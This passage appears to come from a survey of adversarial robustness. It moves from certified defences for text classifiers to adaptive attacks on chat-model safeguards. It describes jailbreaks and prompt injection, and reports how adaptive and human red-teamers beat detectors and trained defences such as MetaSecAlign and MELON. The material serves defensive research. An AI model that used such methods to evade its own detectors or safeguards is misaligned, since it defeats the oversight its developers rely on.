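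If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the lists for the two words will mostly overlap, so most of the random copies could have come from either text. For each word, let the overlap be the smallest share of its list that it has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. A word without synonyms has an overlap of 1. The method multiplies the overlaps of all the words together and computes

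q = 1 − product of the overlaps

No combination of synonyms can change any label's share of the vote by more than q, so the answer is safe if the winning label leads the next one by more than 2q.

Suppose only two words in a sentence have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.95. Then q = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, and a vote of 80% to 20% is safe because the lead of 0.6 exceeds 2q = 0.29. With twenty words that each have an overlap of 0.95, q is about 0.64, and no lead is large enough. The method therefore needs synonym lists that overlap almost completely.

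On IMDB, an ordinary BERT classified 91% of clean reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under TextFooler. With smoothing, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35%. They also used the same small convolutional network to compare smoothing with interval bounds, which other groups had adapted to text. Smoothing certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews, and the better of two interval methods certified 79.74%. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 24.92% and 14.00%. As with images, too much randomness reduced accuracy. Raising the maximum length of the word lists from 100 to 1,000 lowered the small network's accuracy on clean IMDB reviews from 88.09% to 67.54%.

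SAFER's certificates allow an attacker to replace every word at once, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. They do not cover misspellings, added sentences or triggers, so they are more limited than a comparison with the small radii certified for images might suggest. The table includes only synonyms with a similarity of at least 0.8, so it also excludes some swaps that TextFooler permits at its usual threshold of 0.7.

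### Language defences under adaptive attack

Researchers later also used gradient-guided text search against the safeguards of chat models. Defenders now worry mainly about two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

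By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new image defences with adaptive attacks, but this practice did not carry over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most developers tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard attack without adapting it. They called this worse than the practice in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

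Researchers attacked twelve recent language-model defences, adapting the method to each one. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the defences' failures closely resembled earlier ones in vision.

Several defences used a separate detector to flag suspicious text. The attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. They worked by fooling the detector and the model together, as Carlini and Wagner had done with images in 2017. Other defences trained the model on known attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, stopped 98% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with training image classifiers on weak attacks, which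 fails in the same way.

Keeping a defence secret helped a little. MELON, which runs a hidden check on the model's behaviour, failed 76% of the time when the attacker had no explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the group tested them on different tasks. They also do not measure how much computing an attack would need in practice, since the group deliberately allowed itself plenty of computing time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. They object to treating a low score on a fixed list as evidence of robustness, and they found that defences with near-zero scores on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

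Other researchers have reached the same conclusion. In May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* called adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models.

### What did not carry over

The attack budget, which limits how much an attacker may change the input, was the most important thing that language researchers could not take from vision. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that an image attack has to be small because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A chat model should never give out certain information, whatever the user writes, so any text can count as an attack. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless in a test of an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

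Without a perturbation budget, defences are hard to compare and a certificate has no clear set of inputs to cover. SAFER's synonym table defined such a set for film reviews, but no similar table exists for everything a person might type to a chat model.

Success is also harder to measure for attacks on language models, because "harmful" has no formal definition, while an image classifier's label can be checked against the correct one. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it's harmless. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. A chat model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so researchers also need to measure how much a defence reduces the model's usefulness. This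 is hard because a chat model has countless uses, whereas an image classifier's accuracy on clean pictures is a single number.

Automated attacks lost much of their advantage over people when they moved from images to text. On images, PGD finds adversarial examples far better than any person could. Rando and colleagues describe gradient-guided search on text as extremely inefficient and close to random. In a competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, the participants succeeded 100% of the time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defender therefore cannot rely on a standard program like AutoAttack alone and must also recruit skilled people to test the defence. The comparison dates from October 2025, and the search used a language model to suggest changes, so newer models may have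 narrowed the gap.

Many leading models are also available only through their developers' servers. The developers can change these models without notice, so another group may be unable to repeat a test on the same version.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to this pessimistic view. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that the second may generally be true, but argue that it shows progress against typical attacks, while the worst case has barely improved.

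They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness return to narrow problems with clear rules. Limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length, for example, would give text something like the pixel budget. They admit that such problems may still be very hard, since robustness to small pixel changes remains unsolved after a decade of work.
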